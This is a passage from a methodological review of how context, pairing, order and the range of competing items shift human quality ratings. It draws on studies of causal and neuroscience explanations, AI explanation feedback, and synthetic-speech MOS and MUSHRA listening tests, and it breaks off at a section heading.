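Suppose that fluency and completeness count equally, and that raters judge each by where it falls between the lowest and highest values in the set. System A has a fluency of 5 and a completeness of 2, while system B has a fluency of 3 and a completeness of 5. In one set, fluency runs from 3 to 5 and completeness from 1 to 5. On a scale from 1 to 5, A then scores 3.5 and B scores 3.0. In another set, fluency runs from 1 to 5 and completeness from 2 to 5, so A scores 3.0 and B scores 4.0. The order reverses partly because A's two-point advantage in fluency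 covers the whole range in the first set but only half of it in the second.

*The Role of Task and Context in Preference Measurement* reports a reversal of this kind. Participants evaluated apartments described by monthly rent and distance to campus. Some saw a narrow range of rents and a wide range of distances, and others saw the opposite. The order of the same two apartments differed between the two groups.

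The order also differed between choices and attractiveness ratings when the context stayed the same. Across the four combinations of context and task, the apartment that was both closest and most expensive ranked anywhere from the 28th to the 80th percentile of the 25 apartments common to all four. An evaluator who compares ratings given alone with choices made side by side is therefore changing both the layout and the task. So did the experiment that Hsee and colleagues credit as the original demonstration of a joint-separate reversal. One group compared settlements in joint evaluation, and 75% found $600 for themselves and $800 for a neighbour more acceptable than $500 each. The other group rated the settlements in separate evaluation, and 71% rated the equal split higher. The later experiments with programmers and ice cream avoided this problem by asking for a price in both layouts.

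### Companions of unequal quality

Contrast can reverse an order without any trade-off if the two systems have different companions. A simple model of contrast is

score = q + c(q − m)

where q is the explanation's underlying quality, m is the quality of its companion, and c is the strength of the effect. Let c be 0.3, an invented value. Explanation A has a quality of 4.0 and B has 3.8. If raters see A beside an explanation worth 4.6, it scores 4.0 + 0.3 × (−0.6) = 3.82. If they see B beside one worth 2.8, it scores 3.8 + 0.3 × 1.0 = 4.10. B comes out ahead although A is better.

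In general, the gap between the two scores is

(1 + c)(q_A − q_B) − c(m_A − m_B)

so the companions reverse the order when their own difference is large enough. With c at 0.3, A's companion has to be better than B's by more than 4.3 times A's lead over B. Here the lead is 0.2, so a difference of 0.87 between the companions would do, and the actual difference is 1.8. When A leads by a full point, reversal needs a difference of more than 4.3 points, which is impossible on a five-point scale. Unequal companions are mainly a danger for systems that are already close.

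Now show A and B together, so that each is the other's companion. A scores q_A + c(q_A − q_B) and B scores q_B + c(q_B − q_A). Subtracting the second from the first gives

(1 + 2c)(q_A − q_B)

Contrast widens the underlying gap of 0.20 to 0.32, with A at 4.06 and B at 3.74. It exaggerates the difference, much as in what psychologists call distinction bias, but can't reverse the order, even if it is stronger for one explanation than for the other. Under assimilation, c is negative, and at −0.3 the gap would shrink to 0.08. The order would reverse only if c were below −0.5, where each score moves more than halfway towards the other explanation's quality.

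In a set of n explanations, if m is the average quality of the other items, contrast multiplies the gap between A and B by 1 + cn/(n − 1), which is 1.4 for four explanations when c = 0.3. If A and B appear separately but beside the same third explanation, the multiplier is 1 + c, or 1.3. Contrast cannot reverse the order in any of these arrangements.

A companion can affect scores without being on the screen. Hsee asked 83 students to imagine a farewell gift from a friend. Some imagined a $55 coat from a shop where coats cost $50 to $500, and others a $45 scarf from a shop where scarves cost $5 to $50. The scarf group rated their friend as more generous, at 5.63 against 5.00 for the coat group on a scale from 0 to 6. A replication by Vonasch and colleagues found a larger effect. Each group compared the gift with a different standard, which is the same as giving A and B different values of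 m. Raters might do this with explanations too, for example by judging a one-line reason against other one-line reasons and a paragraph against other paragraphs. The order could then reverse once they saw the two together.

If the remembered standard is the same for both systems, scores can change considerably without changing the order. If raters remember an average of 3, A scores 4.30 alone and B 4.04, and both scores fall when the two appear together. Two poor explanations, worth 2.2 and 2.0, would both rise, from 1.96 and 1.70 alone to 2.26 and 1.94 together. Hsee and Leclerc observed this pattern with consumer products. According to Chicago Booth's *Weighing the Options*, their six experiments found that products better than a natural reference point looked more attractive alone, while products worse than it looked more attractive together.

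If unequal companions cause the reversal, the rating data will clearly show the same explanation scoring lower as its companions get better. The reversal should also disappear when A and B have the same companions or appear in the same set. Assigning companions at random makes their average quality similar for both systems, whereas a fixed order may always place one system's explanations straight after a strong competitor's.

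### Scores from different studies

Readers often compare averages published in different studies, say 4.0 for one system and 3.7 for another. The studies may differ in the other explanations shown alongside each one, the instructions, the labels on the scale, the difficulty of the questions and the strictness of the raters. Even when the explanations shown alongside are the same, lenient raters can give the worse system the higher average.

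Suppose raters in one study score every explanation 0.4 above its underlying quality, and raters in another score every explanation 0.2 below. A system with an underlying quality of 3.6 then scores 4.0 in the first study, while a better system, at 3.9, scores 3.7 in the second. Each study still ranks its own systems correctly, but combining their scores in one list puts these two systems in the wrong order.

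Including the same system in both studies would reveal the problem. If that system were worth 3.1, it would score 3.5 with the lenient raters and 2.9 with the strict ones. The first system scores 0.5 above it and the second scores 0.8 above it, so comparing these differences restores the right order. Subtracting the shared system's score works here because the two groups' scores differ by a constant. It can fail if one group also spreads its scores more widely, as range-frequency theory predicts for sets with a narrower range of quality.

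Search engine evaluation is a close parallel, since people judge which documents are relevant and researchers use those judgements to score many systems. *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections* (2025) collected new judgements for an existing test collection. The systems' scores generally fell, although the systems had not changed, so comparing one system's old score with another's new score would have favoured the first. Even when all the systems were scored with the new judgements, their order was not fully stable, and systems based on language models stood out as exceptions. A shared scale therefore removes one source of reversals but not every disagreement between groups of judges.

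### Reversals by chance

The order of two close systems can reverse by chance, even when presentation has no effect. Suppose A is truly better by 0.1 points, individual scores have a standard deviation of 1.0, and 100 raters score each system, one explanation per rater. The standard error of the difference is then 0.14, and B scores higher in about 24% of such studies. Two independent studies of this size disagree about the order 36% of the time. With 400 raters per system, they still disagree 14% of the time. If the systems are equally good, they disagree half the time, however many raters there are. If A's real lead were 0.5 points, two studies with 100 raters per system would disagree less than one time in a thousand.

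Ten systems form 45 pairs, so a few reversals among the closest pairs are to be expected. One system can lead another significantly in one layout but not in the other even when the two gaps are almost the same size, so a difference in significance doesn't show that the layout changed the gap. Hsee instead tested the change in the gap directly, by subtracting the difference in separate evaluation from the difference in joint evaluation and dividing by the standard error of the result.

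That test can show that presentation changed the gap, but not that the order reversed. In another of Hsee's experiments, 116 students priced one or both of two music dictionaries, one with 20,000 entries and a torn cover, the other with 10,000 entries and no damage. The change in the price gap between layouts was highly significant. Students who saw both clearly valued the bigger dictionary more. Those who saw only one priced the undamaged dictionary higher on average, but the p-value for that difference was 0.1. A firm claim of reversal requires a reliable lead for A in one layout and for B in the other.

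Repeating a study without changing its layout gives a useful baseline. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) defines a suitable measure, the proportion of pairs of studies in which every significant difference in the first has the same direction in the second. Near-ties in the first study don't count against the method. An evaluator could calculate this proportion for repeated separate evaluations, then for separate evaluations followed by joint ones. If it is no lower when joint evaluations come second, the reversals are not evidence that presentation had an effect.

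## Experiments on explanations judged alone and together

Most of the experiments described so far used dots, salaries, faces or consumer goods. Only a few have tested how presentation affects judgments of explanations, and psychologists wrote most of those explanations themselves instead of taking them from AI systems.

### Causal explanations, alone and in pairs

In *An Empirical investigation of JointSeparate Effect on Preference of Causal Explanation*, Shimojo, Miwa and Terai tested whether people judge causal explanations differently in joint and separate evaluation. They looked at simplicity (using fewer causes) and latent scope (predicting effects that nobody has observed).

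Latent scope is easiest to see in a medical example. Suppose a patient has a fever and nobody has tested the patient's blood. Disease X causes only fever, while disease Y causes fever and a change in the blood, so Y has latent scope. If the two diseases are equally common and always cause fever, Bayes' rule makes them equally likely:

P(X | fever) / P(Y | fever) = [P(fever | X) × P(X)] / [P(fever | Y) × P(Y)] = 1

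The calculation leaves out the blood test because nobody has done it. But earlier experiments found that people consider an explanation like Y less likely.

Shimojo and colleagues found that latent scope had a large effect on how good an explanation seemed, whether people judged it alone or with another, so changing the layout doesn't remove this bias. The effect of simplicity did differ between the two layouts, but only when participants judged two explanations at the same time. The difference did not appear when they rated the explanations again after finishing all their ratings.

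Some forms let raters revise their scores after they have seen everything. If the result for second ratings holds for AI explanations, letting raters revise is no substitute for joint evaluation, perhaps because people stay close to the score they have already given.

However, the abstract gives no sample size, rating scale, averages or effect sizes, and it leaves out whether simplicity counted for more in joint or in separate evaluation. If the number of causes has low evaluability, it should count for more in joint evaluation, but the abstract doesn't show whether the experiment supports that prediction.

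In a later paper by the same researchers, *How Does Explanatory Virtue Determine Probability Estimation?*, Shimojo, Miwa and Terai (2020) asked 221 students to estimate the probability that fictional patients had fictional diseases. Each student read four explanations on separate pages and could not turn to the other pages while working on one. At the end, the students reread all four and could change their estimates. No group judged the explanations only side by side, so the experiment does not compare the layouts.

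Scope had a large effect in all three versions of the experiment, but simplicity had no significant effect in any. When an explanation used two causes, the researchers gave the students the probability of both occurring together, so the students had no mathematical reason to favour a single cause. In a second experiment, telling students about the structure of the explanations made both properties matter more, especially simplicity. Students could evidently use simplicity once something drew their attention to it. Seeing a second explanation with a different number of causes might also draw their attention to it.

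*Evaluating computational models of explanation using human judgments* (2013) is closer to AI because computational models produced some of the explanations. Others came from people in an earlier experiment. The researchers recruited 245 participants, excluded about a third, and asked the rest to rate several explanations together, each on its own slider from "Very Bad Explanation" to "Very Good Explanation".

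The researchers then turned each person's ratings into ranks. They had to assume only that a higher rating meant a better explanation, not that everyone used the slider the same way. Ranks remove differences in how widely people spread their scores, but they don't show how an explanation would have scored alone. No group in this experiment rated the explanations separately.

### Irrelevant neuroscience, one explanation at a time

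A larger body of research tests whether people prefer explanations that include irrelevant references to the brain. One example concerns the "curse of knowledge", the tendency of people who know a fact to overestimate how many others know it. A good explanation is that people have trouble taking the point of view of someone who doesn't know the fact. A bad one is that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know, which only repeats the finding. Researchers then add to either explanation that brain scans point to circuitry in the frontal lobe, though this doesn't help explain the finding.

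Weisberg, Keil and colleagues introduced this method in 2008. *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) describes the original design. In the first study, 81 novices rated both good and bad explanations, but each person saw only explanations with neuroscience or only explanations without it. Adding neuroscience raised novices' ratings of bad explanations. It did not raise experts' ratings of them, and experts found good explanations less satisfying when they included neuroscience. No novice saw explanations both with and without neuroscience, so the novices' preference can't have come from comparing the two.

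The effect might have come partly from the wording. Fernandez-Duque, Evans and colleagues (2015), in *Superfluous Neuroscience Information Makes Explanations of Psychological Phenomena More Appealing*, point out that the added neuroscience changed the structure of the bad explanations. It moved the repetition into a separate sentence, when before it had come straight after "because", where readers could easily spot it.

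Fernandez-Duque and colleagues therefore put the neuroscience at the end and left the explanation itself unchanged. In their first experiment, 91 students each rated 18 explanations. The neuroscience raised ratings of both good and bad explanations, and adding a brain image made no further difference.

The design was within-subjects, since every student saw explanations with and without neuroscience. But each explanation concerned a different phenomenon, so no student saw the same explanation in both forms. Students may have noticed that only some explanations mentioned the brain, but they could not check what the neuroscience added to any one of them.

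In *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015) also separated the effect of neuroscience from that of length. The methods section of their first study lists 381 participants, although the abstract gives 322. Each participant rated four explanations, one at a time, from −3 to 3. A participant's four explanations were either all long or all short, and either all of them mentioned neuroscience or none did.

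Good explanations averaged 0.58 and bad ones −0.13, a gap of 0.71 points. Explanations with neuroscience averaged 0.23 points more than those without, about a third of the gap between good and bad, and long ones averaged 0.22 more than short ones.

#### A case of strictly separate evaluation

Even in those studies, each person rated several explanations. Väth and colleagues report a classroom experiment, run between 2008 and 2022, in which 887 biology and biochemistry students in Göttingen rated only one each. Each student received a slip of paper with one of four explanations of the curse of knowledge and rated it from −2 to 2.

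The students rated the good explanation 0.83 without neuroscience and 0.28 with it. The bad explanation scored about the same either way, −0.04 without and 0.07 with. The 0.55-point drop for the good explanation is too large to be due to chance, because with about 222 students per version, the standard error of the difference would be no more than 0.19 points even if the ratings were spread as widely as the scale allows.

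So raters can give padded explanations lower scores without seeing a plain version beside them. But these raters were science students in a lecture on good scientific practice, and they rated explanations of only one phenomenon. Results also varied between years, and the pattern became stable only after about 400 ratings.

Väth and colleagues then ran an online study in which 430 people each rated up to four explanations of different phenomena on a scale from −3 to 3. Good explanations averaged 0.89 and bad ones 0.20. Mentioning neuroscience in an explanation raised ratings mainly among people with less expertise.

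The online study included the curse of knowledge, which allows a rough comparison between separate evaluation and sequential presentation. The online figures below come from participants whose education ranged from a general university degree to a doctorate in neuroscience or a related field. The paper appears to swap the two studies' figures when it compares them, since the figures it gives there for the online study nearly match the classroom results it reported earlier. The table corrects for this.

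| Explanation of the curse of knowledge | Classroom, one explanation each (−2 to 2) | Online, up to four in sequence (−3 to 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Good, without neuroscience | 0.83 | 1.56 |
| Good, with neuroscience | 0.28 | 1.00 |
| Bad, without neuroscience | −0.04 | −0.33 |
| Bad, with neuroscience | 0.07 | −0.40 |

For explanations without neuroscience, the gap between the ratings of good and bad explanations is 22% of the scale in the classroom and 32% online. We would expect a wider gap online if seeing other explanations helps people judge quality. But the participants and scales differed, and each version of each explanation received only 16 to 32 ratings in the whole online survey. The table uses only some of those ratings, so the difference between the gaps could easily be noise.

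The online study gives better evidence about the effect of position, because the researchers randomised the order of the explanations. Later explanations received higher ratings. In the statistical model, moving an explanation from first to fourth place raised the log-odds of a higher rating by about 0.45, which is about two-thirds of the 0.70 increase from replacing a bad explanation with a good one.

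The cause of this rise is unclear. Half of the explanations were bad, so participants may have lowered their standards as they went along, which would fit adaptation-level theory. Or they may have become more lenient for reasons unrelated to the other explanations. Either way, a study that always shows one system's explanations last could give that system an unfair advantage.

### Choosing between a good explanation and a bad one

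In their second study, Weisberg and colleagues showed people two explanations of the same phenomenon and asked which was more satisfying. One was always good and the other bad, and participants could also answer that both were equal. The methods section lists 260 participants and the abstract 255. Each participant made four choices, all of the same kind:

| What the pair contained | Good explanation chosen |
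|---|---|
| Neuroscience in both | 72.0% |
| Neuroscience in neither | 63.5% |
| Neuroscience only in the bad one | 51.7% |

Random guessing would pick the good explanation a third of the time. When only the bad explanation mentioned the brain, people did better than that but worse than with the other pairs, so the neuroscience still appealed to people who saw both explanations.

The good explanation came out ahead under both presentations, so the order did not reverse. Even if nobody had answered "equal", participants would have chosen the bad explanation at most 48.3% of the time. In the first study, where people rated explanations one at a time, subtracting the advantage of neuroscience from the advantage of quality puts a good explanation without neuroscience about 0.5 points above a bad one with it.

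The two studies can't show whether neuroscience had a stronger effect in joint evaluation. The first collected absolute ratings, while the second collected relative judgements, used only short explanations, and asked people to justify each choice. Any of these changes could explain a difference in results.

The effect in the second study came mainly from undergraduates. Their odds of choosing the good explanation were about three times as high when neither explanation mentioned neuroscience as when only the bad one did. Among workers recruited through Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, the difference between these two conditions was not significant.

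The justifications suggest that comparison didn't expose the padding partly because many participants noticed the added neuroscience but took it for a strength. In the two conditions that included neuroscience, 58% of justifications mentioned the brain or used neuroscience terms from the explanations, and 84% of those cited the brain in an explanation's favour. One participant wrote that "brain scans and timing seem more accurate". Others saw the problem, including an undergraduate who objected that naming a brain area only shows where the processing happens.

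Comparison also helped little when the explanations were too similar. In the good explanation of one phenomenon, seeing and imagining an object used the "same process", while in the bad one they led to the same "array of responses". About twice as many people answered "equal" for this phenomenon as for the others, and some wrote that the two explanations meant the same thing. The separate ratings in the first study had also shown little difference between them.

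### Why neuroscience may appeal more when people can compare

Irrelevant neuroscience had a larger effect on the appeal of explanations in within-subjects designs, according to a meta-analysis of 60 experiments that Väth and colleagues cite in support of the effect. One might expect comparison to weaken the effect, since a person who sees an explanation with and without the extra sentence should be able to tell that the sentence explains nothing.

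The 60 experiments came from 28 publications and included 13,088 observations. The meta-analysis measured each effect with Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in standard deviations. Eight experiments had unusually large or small effects, and the comparisons between groups leave them out:

| Experiments | Average effect of neuroscience (g) |
|---|---|
| All 60 | 0.25 |
| The 52 without outliers | 0.20 |
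| Within-subjects | 0.28 |
| Between-subjects | 0.18 |
| Between-subjects, rating satisfaction, quality or understanding | 0.28 |
| Between-subjects, rating how convincing the material was | 0.09 |

The difference between 0.28 and 0.18 is statistically significant (p = 0.012). Noticing a difference is easier than judging whether it matters. Suppose someone added to the shorter reason about vitamin C that white blood cells contain a lot of the vitamin. This is true but irrelevant to whether the vitamin prevented colds in the trial. A rater who sees both versions will notice at once that one contains more science, but still has to work out that the extra science doesn't matter.

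If that account is right, comparing two explanations makes people pay more attention to whatever differs between them, whether or not it should count. In Hsee's experiments, the attributes that got more weight in comparison, such as programming experience, were usually worth caring about, but with explanations the more noticeable attribute may be padding.

However, the meta-analysis is weak evidence for this account because the experiments were not randomly assigned to their designs. Researchers who chose within-subjects designs may also have chosen different questions, materials and participants, any of which could make the effect larger. Randomly assigning people to see one explanation or two should even out those differences between the groups, so the remaining gap can be attributed to the layout.

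The gap between within-subjects and between-subjects experiments may be due entirely to the questions people answered. Between-subjects experiments that asked about satisfaction, quality or understanding had an average effect of 0.28, the same as the within-subjects experiments. The overall between-subjects average is lower partly because some experiments asked whether the material was convincing, and neuroscience had little effect on those answers. Others asked about court cases, with varied results.

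Comparison may still have an effect. The within-subjects group mixed different kinds of questions, so it doesn't closely match the between-subjects experiments on satisfaction. Some of the largest effects also came from experiments that combined a within-subjects design with questions about satisfaction, and the meta-analysis had removed three of these as outliers. And at least one within-subjects experiment, by Fernandez-Duque and colleagues, did not allow a direct comparison.

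#### When a brain image comes second

Schweitzer, Baker and Risko (2013) examined comparison more directly in *Fooled By the Brain*, pairing scientific information with brain images instead of sentences about the brain. In their first four experiments, they found no sign that the images influenced people's judgements. In a fifth, they found an effect when people could compare a brain image with other graphics.

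According to the meta-analysis, the effect of the brain image in that fifth experiment depended on the order of presentation. Material with the image scored 0.5 standard deviations higher than the control material when the image came second, but the difference was −0.02 when the image came first. The meta-analysis combined these into a single effect of 0.24, which hides the influence of order.

People probably needed something to compare the image with. A commentary from KNKX (2013), an American public radio station, suggests that brain images may matter when they stand out and people lack a more reliable way to judge the research.

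But the two figures also fit a simpler account. Suppose the image always adds b to a score, and whatever comes second gains p. Then:

- Image second: b + p = 0.50
- Image first: b − p = −0.02

Solving these gives b = 0.24 and p = 0.26. A constant preference for the image and a general rise for the second item would therefore produce exactly the same results without any comparison. Such a rise is plausible because later explanations received higher ratings in the online study by Väth and colleagues.

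The first four experiments count against this account, because they found no constant preference for brain images. But the fifth also used weaker arguments and a more realistic three-dimensional image, and these changes could have created such a preference. To settle this, researchers would need to know how much ratings rise when neither item has a brain image, or when both do.

### Explanations from an AI model

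In *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-based Interaction* (2026), Pesenti, Bogani and colleagues tested order effects on people who correct a model's explanations. Developers can use these corrections to improve the model. Earlier studies disagreed about whether order matters. Nourani and colleagues (2021) found that people relied too much on a system if they saw it succeed early and underestimated it if they saw early errors. Honeycutt and colleagues (2020) found that order had no effect on trust across several sessions.

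Pesenti and colleagues ran two experiments with 713 participants in total. Each participant saw blurred photographs containing a face, with a box showing where a model had supposedly found it. The box was the model's explanation for classifying the photograph as one with a face. Participants had six seconds to confirm the box or move it. The model was fictional, so the researchers could decide when it made mistakes.

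In the first experiment, 359 people judged the same 40 photographs, and the model was correct on 60% of them. Its accuracy rose from 40% in the first half to 80% in the second for one group, fell from 80% to 40% for another, and stayed at 60% for the third.

Order had little influence. Participants' boxes covered about three-quarters of the correct area in every group. The clearest effect was on difficult photographs where the model's box was wrong. Participants' own boxes overlapped with the wrong ones by 19% in the group that saw the model improve, compared with 24% in the other two groups. Participants who saw more errors early may have trusted the model a little less when they were unsure. If so, the effect resembles assimilation, because poor explanations made people less willing to accept later ones. Yet the groups rated the model's accuracy and trustworthiness almost identically.

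The second experiment is closer to a test of companions. Its 354 participants completed two sessions of 40 photographs, and the researchers told them that the model had been updated in between. In the first session, the model was right 40%, 60% or 80% of the time, depending on the group. In the second, it was right 60% of the time for every group.

A strong contrast effect would have led people who used the worst model first to rate the second session's model highest. They rated its accuracy and trustworthiness 3.38 on average on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.34 among people who used the best model first. The 95% confidence interval for this difference, calculated from the reported spread of the ratings, is about −0.27 to 0.35. A contrast effect of half a point is therefore unlikely, but one of a quarter of a point remains possible. Contrast and assimilation may also have cancelled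 each other out.

Ratings of written explanations could be much more sensitive to order than ratings of boxes drawn on photographs. People can usually tell whether a box surrounds the face in a photograph without seeing other boxes, but a rater who reads a paragraph has no such check on whether it is complete. It may be significant that the clearest order effect in the first experiment appeared on the difficult photographs, where the right answer was hardest to see. The participants also rated the model as a whole, not each explanation.

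A direct test would randomly assign people to rate the same AI explanations either alone or side by side. Literature searches found no such experiment, although they were not exhaustive. Researchers therefore often choose a layout based on how they expect comparison to affect ratings, without measuring the effect.

Manderlier and colleagues avoided comparisons between types of film explanation to measure the "intrinsic value" of each. No group in their study saw the types together, so the study can't show how much comparing them would have changed the scores.

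## Speech and audio tests that change the competing systems

Speech researchers have run a type of experiment that nobody seems to have run on AI explanations. They took recordings that listeners had already rated and had new listeners rate them in a test where the other recordings were different. Most of these experiments used the mean opinion score (MOS), the standard measure of synthetic speech quality. Listeners hear clips one at a time and rate each from 1 to 5, and a system's score is the average of its ratings.

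### The same voices in smaller, better sets

Cooper and Yamagishi (2023), in *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*, started with 187 systems that listeners had rated in one large test. Most of the systems turn text into speech or one voice into another, and a few are recordings of human speakers. Cooper and Yamagishi ranked the systems by their original scores and ran new tests with the best 93, 46, 23 and 11. These tests reused clips from the original test but had new listeners, each of whom took part in only one. Each time the researchers halved the number of systems, they doubled the number of clips per system, so each listener still rated about 180 clips.

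| Systems in the test | Listeners | Ratings per system | Largest fall in a system's score | Significant differences among the top 11 (out of 55 pairs) | Rank correlation with the original test, top 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 187 (original) | 304 | 304 | – | 2 | – |
| 93 | 64 | 128 | 1.05 | 11 | 0.83 |
| 46 | 64 | 256 | 1.11 | 17 | 0.68 |
| 23 | 48 | 384 | 0.89 | 25 | 0.63 |
| 11 | 24 | 384 | 1.28 | 25 | 0.31 |

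The system that fell 1.28 points was BC2011-G, from the 2011 Blizzard Challenge, a speech synthesis competition. It had been among the best 11 of 187 but came last in the smallest test. In general, the systems that ranked low in their new set fell the most, while a few of the best rose slightly. The largest rise was 0.15 points, for recordings of a professional audiobook reader.

In the original test, no listener gave a 1 to any clip from the top 11 systems. When new listeners heard only those 11, they gave many 1s, as range-frequency theory would predict. This tendency to use the whole scale, however narrow the range of quality, is called range-equalising bias.

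But high ratings remained more common than low ones in all the new tests, so listeners did not spread their ratings evenly over the scale. The distributions were strongly skewed even in the smallest sets, where listeners never heard the poor systems. Listeners evidently kept some absolute sense of quality, probably from a lifetime of hearing people talk.

Listeners heard the clips one at a time, so the context was their memory of earlier clips. Showing raters one item per screen therefore does not by itself prevent the other items in a test from influencing scores.

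#### Could the new listeners explain the falls?

Scores for the same clips can shift when the listeners change. For *ODAQ* (2024), Torcoli, Wu and colleagues ran the same test with expert listeners at laboratories in Germany and the United States. The American laboratory's listeners scored the test's two standard low-quality clips, which lacked high frequencies, about 6 to 12 points higher on a 100-point scale than the German laboratory's listeners did. The gap was generally smaller for better clips, and for one type of damage the two laboratories' scores matched almost perfectly.

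Stricter listeners probably don't explain most of the falls in score that Cooper and Yamagishi found, though. If strictness mainly affected the poorer clips, as it may have done in the two laboratories, the falls should have shrunk as the poorer systems dropped out, but the largest fall stayed at around one point in every test. Cooper and Yamagishi also recruited listeners in the same way for all the new tests, yet BC2011-G lost another 0.39 points between the test with 23 systems and the test with 11.

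Luck is unlikely to explain the fall of 1.28. Some systems chosen for their high scores will have been lucky, and their scores should fall in any repeat. But if individual ratings have a standard deviation of about 1, the average of 304 ratings has a standard error of only 0.06, far too small to produce a fall that large.

### More significant differences, but no proof of reversals

Without the very poor voices, the scores of the good ones spread out, and the number of significant differences among the top 11 systems rose from 2 to 25.

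More data can't be the whole reason, because the test with 93 systems found 11 differences with fewer than half as many ratings per system as the original. The statistical correction may have helped. Cooper and Yamagishi used the Bonferroni method, which sets a stricter threshold when a test compares more pairs. There are 17,391 possible pairs among 187 systems, but only 55 among 11. If they counted every pair in each test, a difference needed a p-value below 0.000003 in the original and below 0.0009 in the smallest. But the tests with 23 and 11 systems found the same number of differences, although their thresholds differed.

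The original test barely established an order among the top 11 systems, five of which were human speakers. Only two of the 55 pairs differed significantly, and both kept their order and significance in the new tests. The pairs that changed order had all been too close to separate, and some changes among near-ties are expected by chance. The rank correlation of 0.31 is therefore not proof that the order reversed or that it depended heavily on the other systems in the test.

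A later competition suggests that the clips contained more information about the systems' order than the original ratings did. *The VoiceMOS Challenge 2024* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) asked teams to build programs that predict listeners' scores. Teams could train their programs on the original ratings and had to predict the order of the systems in the tests with 46 and 23 systems. The organisers' own program reached a rank correlation of 0.75 for the 46 systems and 0.61 for the 23. Most teams also struggled with the smaller set, but one reached 0.95. If the order had depended mainly on which other voices people heard, a program trained on ratings from a different context could hardly have come so close.

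Scores for individual clips moved further than scores for whole systems. *AlignNet* (Pieper and Voran, 2024) reports that one clip's average ranged from 1.8 to 4.5 across the five tests. For 41% of the clips in one test, the average differed by more than a point in one of the other tests. Some of this movement is noise, since each clip received only 4 to 12 ratings per test. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1, an average of four ratings and an average of eight ratings would differ by more than a point about 10% of the time even if the context had no effect.

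### Old voices beside new ones

In *Back to the Future*, Le Maguer, King and Harte (2022) added stronger competitors instead of removing weaker ones as Cooper and Yamagishi did. They retested the best example of each older technique from the 2013 Blizzard Challenge alongside four systems that use neural networks. The older systems scored a full point lower than they had in 2013.

Cooper and Yamagishi note that the three older systems kept their order, but that a significant difference between two of them disappeared. Adding better voices narrowed the differences among the old ones, whereas in the smaller sets, removing poor voices had widened the differences among the good ones.

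People had become used to better synthetic voices in the nine years between the two tests, so the old systems might have scored lower in 2022 even without new competitors. The same three researchers later ran four more experiments based on the 2013 challenge and found an effect that time alone would not produce. *Innovative Research Sheds Light on Limitations of Popular Evaluation Metric*, an article from ADAPT, the Irish research centre that led the work, reports that scores were sensitive to the presence of both better and worse systems.

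The published scores of Tacotron 2, a speech synthesiser, have also fallen, from 4.53 in 2018 to 4.20 in a 2020 study and 3.01 in a 2022 study. Cooper and Yamagishi, who collected these figures, stress that the studies differ too much for a valid comparison, but one would expect a decline if competing systems keep improving. The problem still affects people who train programs on ratings from several tests. *Unseen but not Unknown* (2026) calls it the "corpus effect" and gives the example of a clip that averages 3.0 in one experiment and 3.8 in another.

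### Direct comparison with fixed reference items

ADAPT's article recommends a different method, MUSHRA, until researchers develop something better. In this form of joint evaluation, listeners switch freely between several versions of the same recording and rate each from 0 to 100. Every set includes the undamaged original, both openly labelled and hidden among the other versions, and deliberately degraded versions called anchors. Because the same items are at the top and bottom of every set, one might expect the scores in between to stay the same.

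Zieliński (2015), in *Is a Multi-Slider Interface Layout Responsible for a Stimulus Spacing Bias*, showed that scores can move a long way when the competing versions change. The experiment used 20 seconds of jazz-rock and a filter that removes high frequencies, so a lower cut-off makes the music duller. The 120 listeners, who had never taken part in a listening test, each rated one of two sets of 11 versions. Six versions, including the original and two anchors with cut-offs of 7 and 3.5 kHz, were in both sets. The other five were fairly good in one set and fairly poor in the other.

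The 7 kHz anchor scored 27.3 points higher among the poor versions than among the good ones. It ranked eighth from the bottom among the poor versions and third from the bottom among the good ones. Range-frequency theory with equal weights predicts a 25-point shift for this difference in rank. Scores near the ends of the scale shifted much less.

Zieliński uses the term stimulus spacing bias for the tendency to space scores evenly even when the items are unevenly spaced in quality. Range-equalising bias is the tendency to stretch the scores to fill the scale. Including items of fixed quality at both ends can limit this stretching, but it can't stop raters from spreading out the items in between. Zieliński cites 2007 experiments with experienced listeners in which spacing shifted scores by up to 22% of the scale and changing the range shifted them by up to 13%. Another study of experienced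 listeners found a spacing effect of 17%. Inexperienced listeners may therefore be more susceptible, though this compares separate studies.

Half of the listeners in the 2015 experiment saw a single slider for the version they had selected, instead of a row of sliders. Zieliński had suspected that people space their scores evenly because they can see all the sliders at once. But the bias was 3.6 points larger with the single slider. Although these listeners could not see their other scores, they could still compare the sounds by switching between versions.

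Verbal labels don't give scores a fixed meaning. In *Exploring stimulus spacing bias in MUSHRA listening tests*, Balyka and Zielinski (2025) had more than 120 inexperienced listeners rate sets of mostly good or mostly poor clips on scales with and without labels. The spacing of the clips distorted the scale more than the labels did. An earlier review of such biases, *On Some Biases Encountered in Modern Audio Quality Listening Tests (Part 2)* (Zielinski, 2016), concluded that the methods are "inherently relative" and that researchers should not interpret a score literally by the label beside it.

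Anchors can themselves receive odd scores. In *Expanding and Analyzing ODAQ* (2025), one group of listeners rated the 7 kHz anchor too low, almost as low as the 3.5 kHz anchor. These listeners were trained to hear faults in audio but typically had no experience with MUSHRA.

#### A stronger competitor that changed little

Not every new competitor moves the other scores. Varadhan, Gulati and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking MUSHRA*, tested three Hindi speech systems, then repeated the test with a stronger system, XTTS, and a second copy of one of the original three:

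| Item | Original test | With XTTS added |
|---|---|---|
| FastSpeech2 | 64.2 | 63.1 |
| StyleTTS2 | 66.7 | 65.2 |
| VITS | 67.7 | 69.0 (second copy 68.5) |
| Degraded human speech (anchor) | 70.8 | 73.6 |
| XTTS | – | 73.7 |
| Human speech (hidden reference) | 84.2 | 76.4 |

Adding XTTS moved the scores of the three original systems by less than two points and left their order unchanged. This is evidence against the idea that adding any stronger system lowers the others' scores, but it does not contradict the other experiments. XTTS scored about the same as the anchor and below human speech, so it did not extend the range or make good items much more common. Le Maguer and colleagues changed the set far more by adding four modern systems to three old ones.

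The human speech's average score fell by almost eight points, to 76.39. Varadhan and colleagues report the same average for a different version of the Hindi test, so one of the figures may be a copying error.

### Two reversals between test formats

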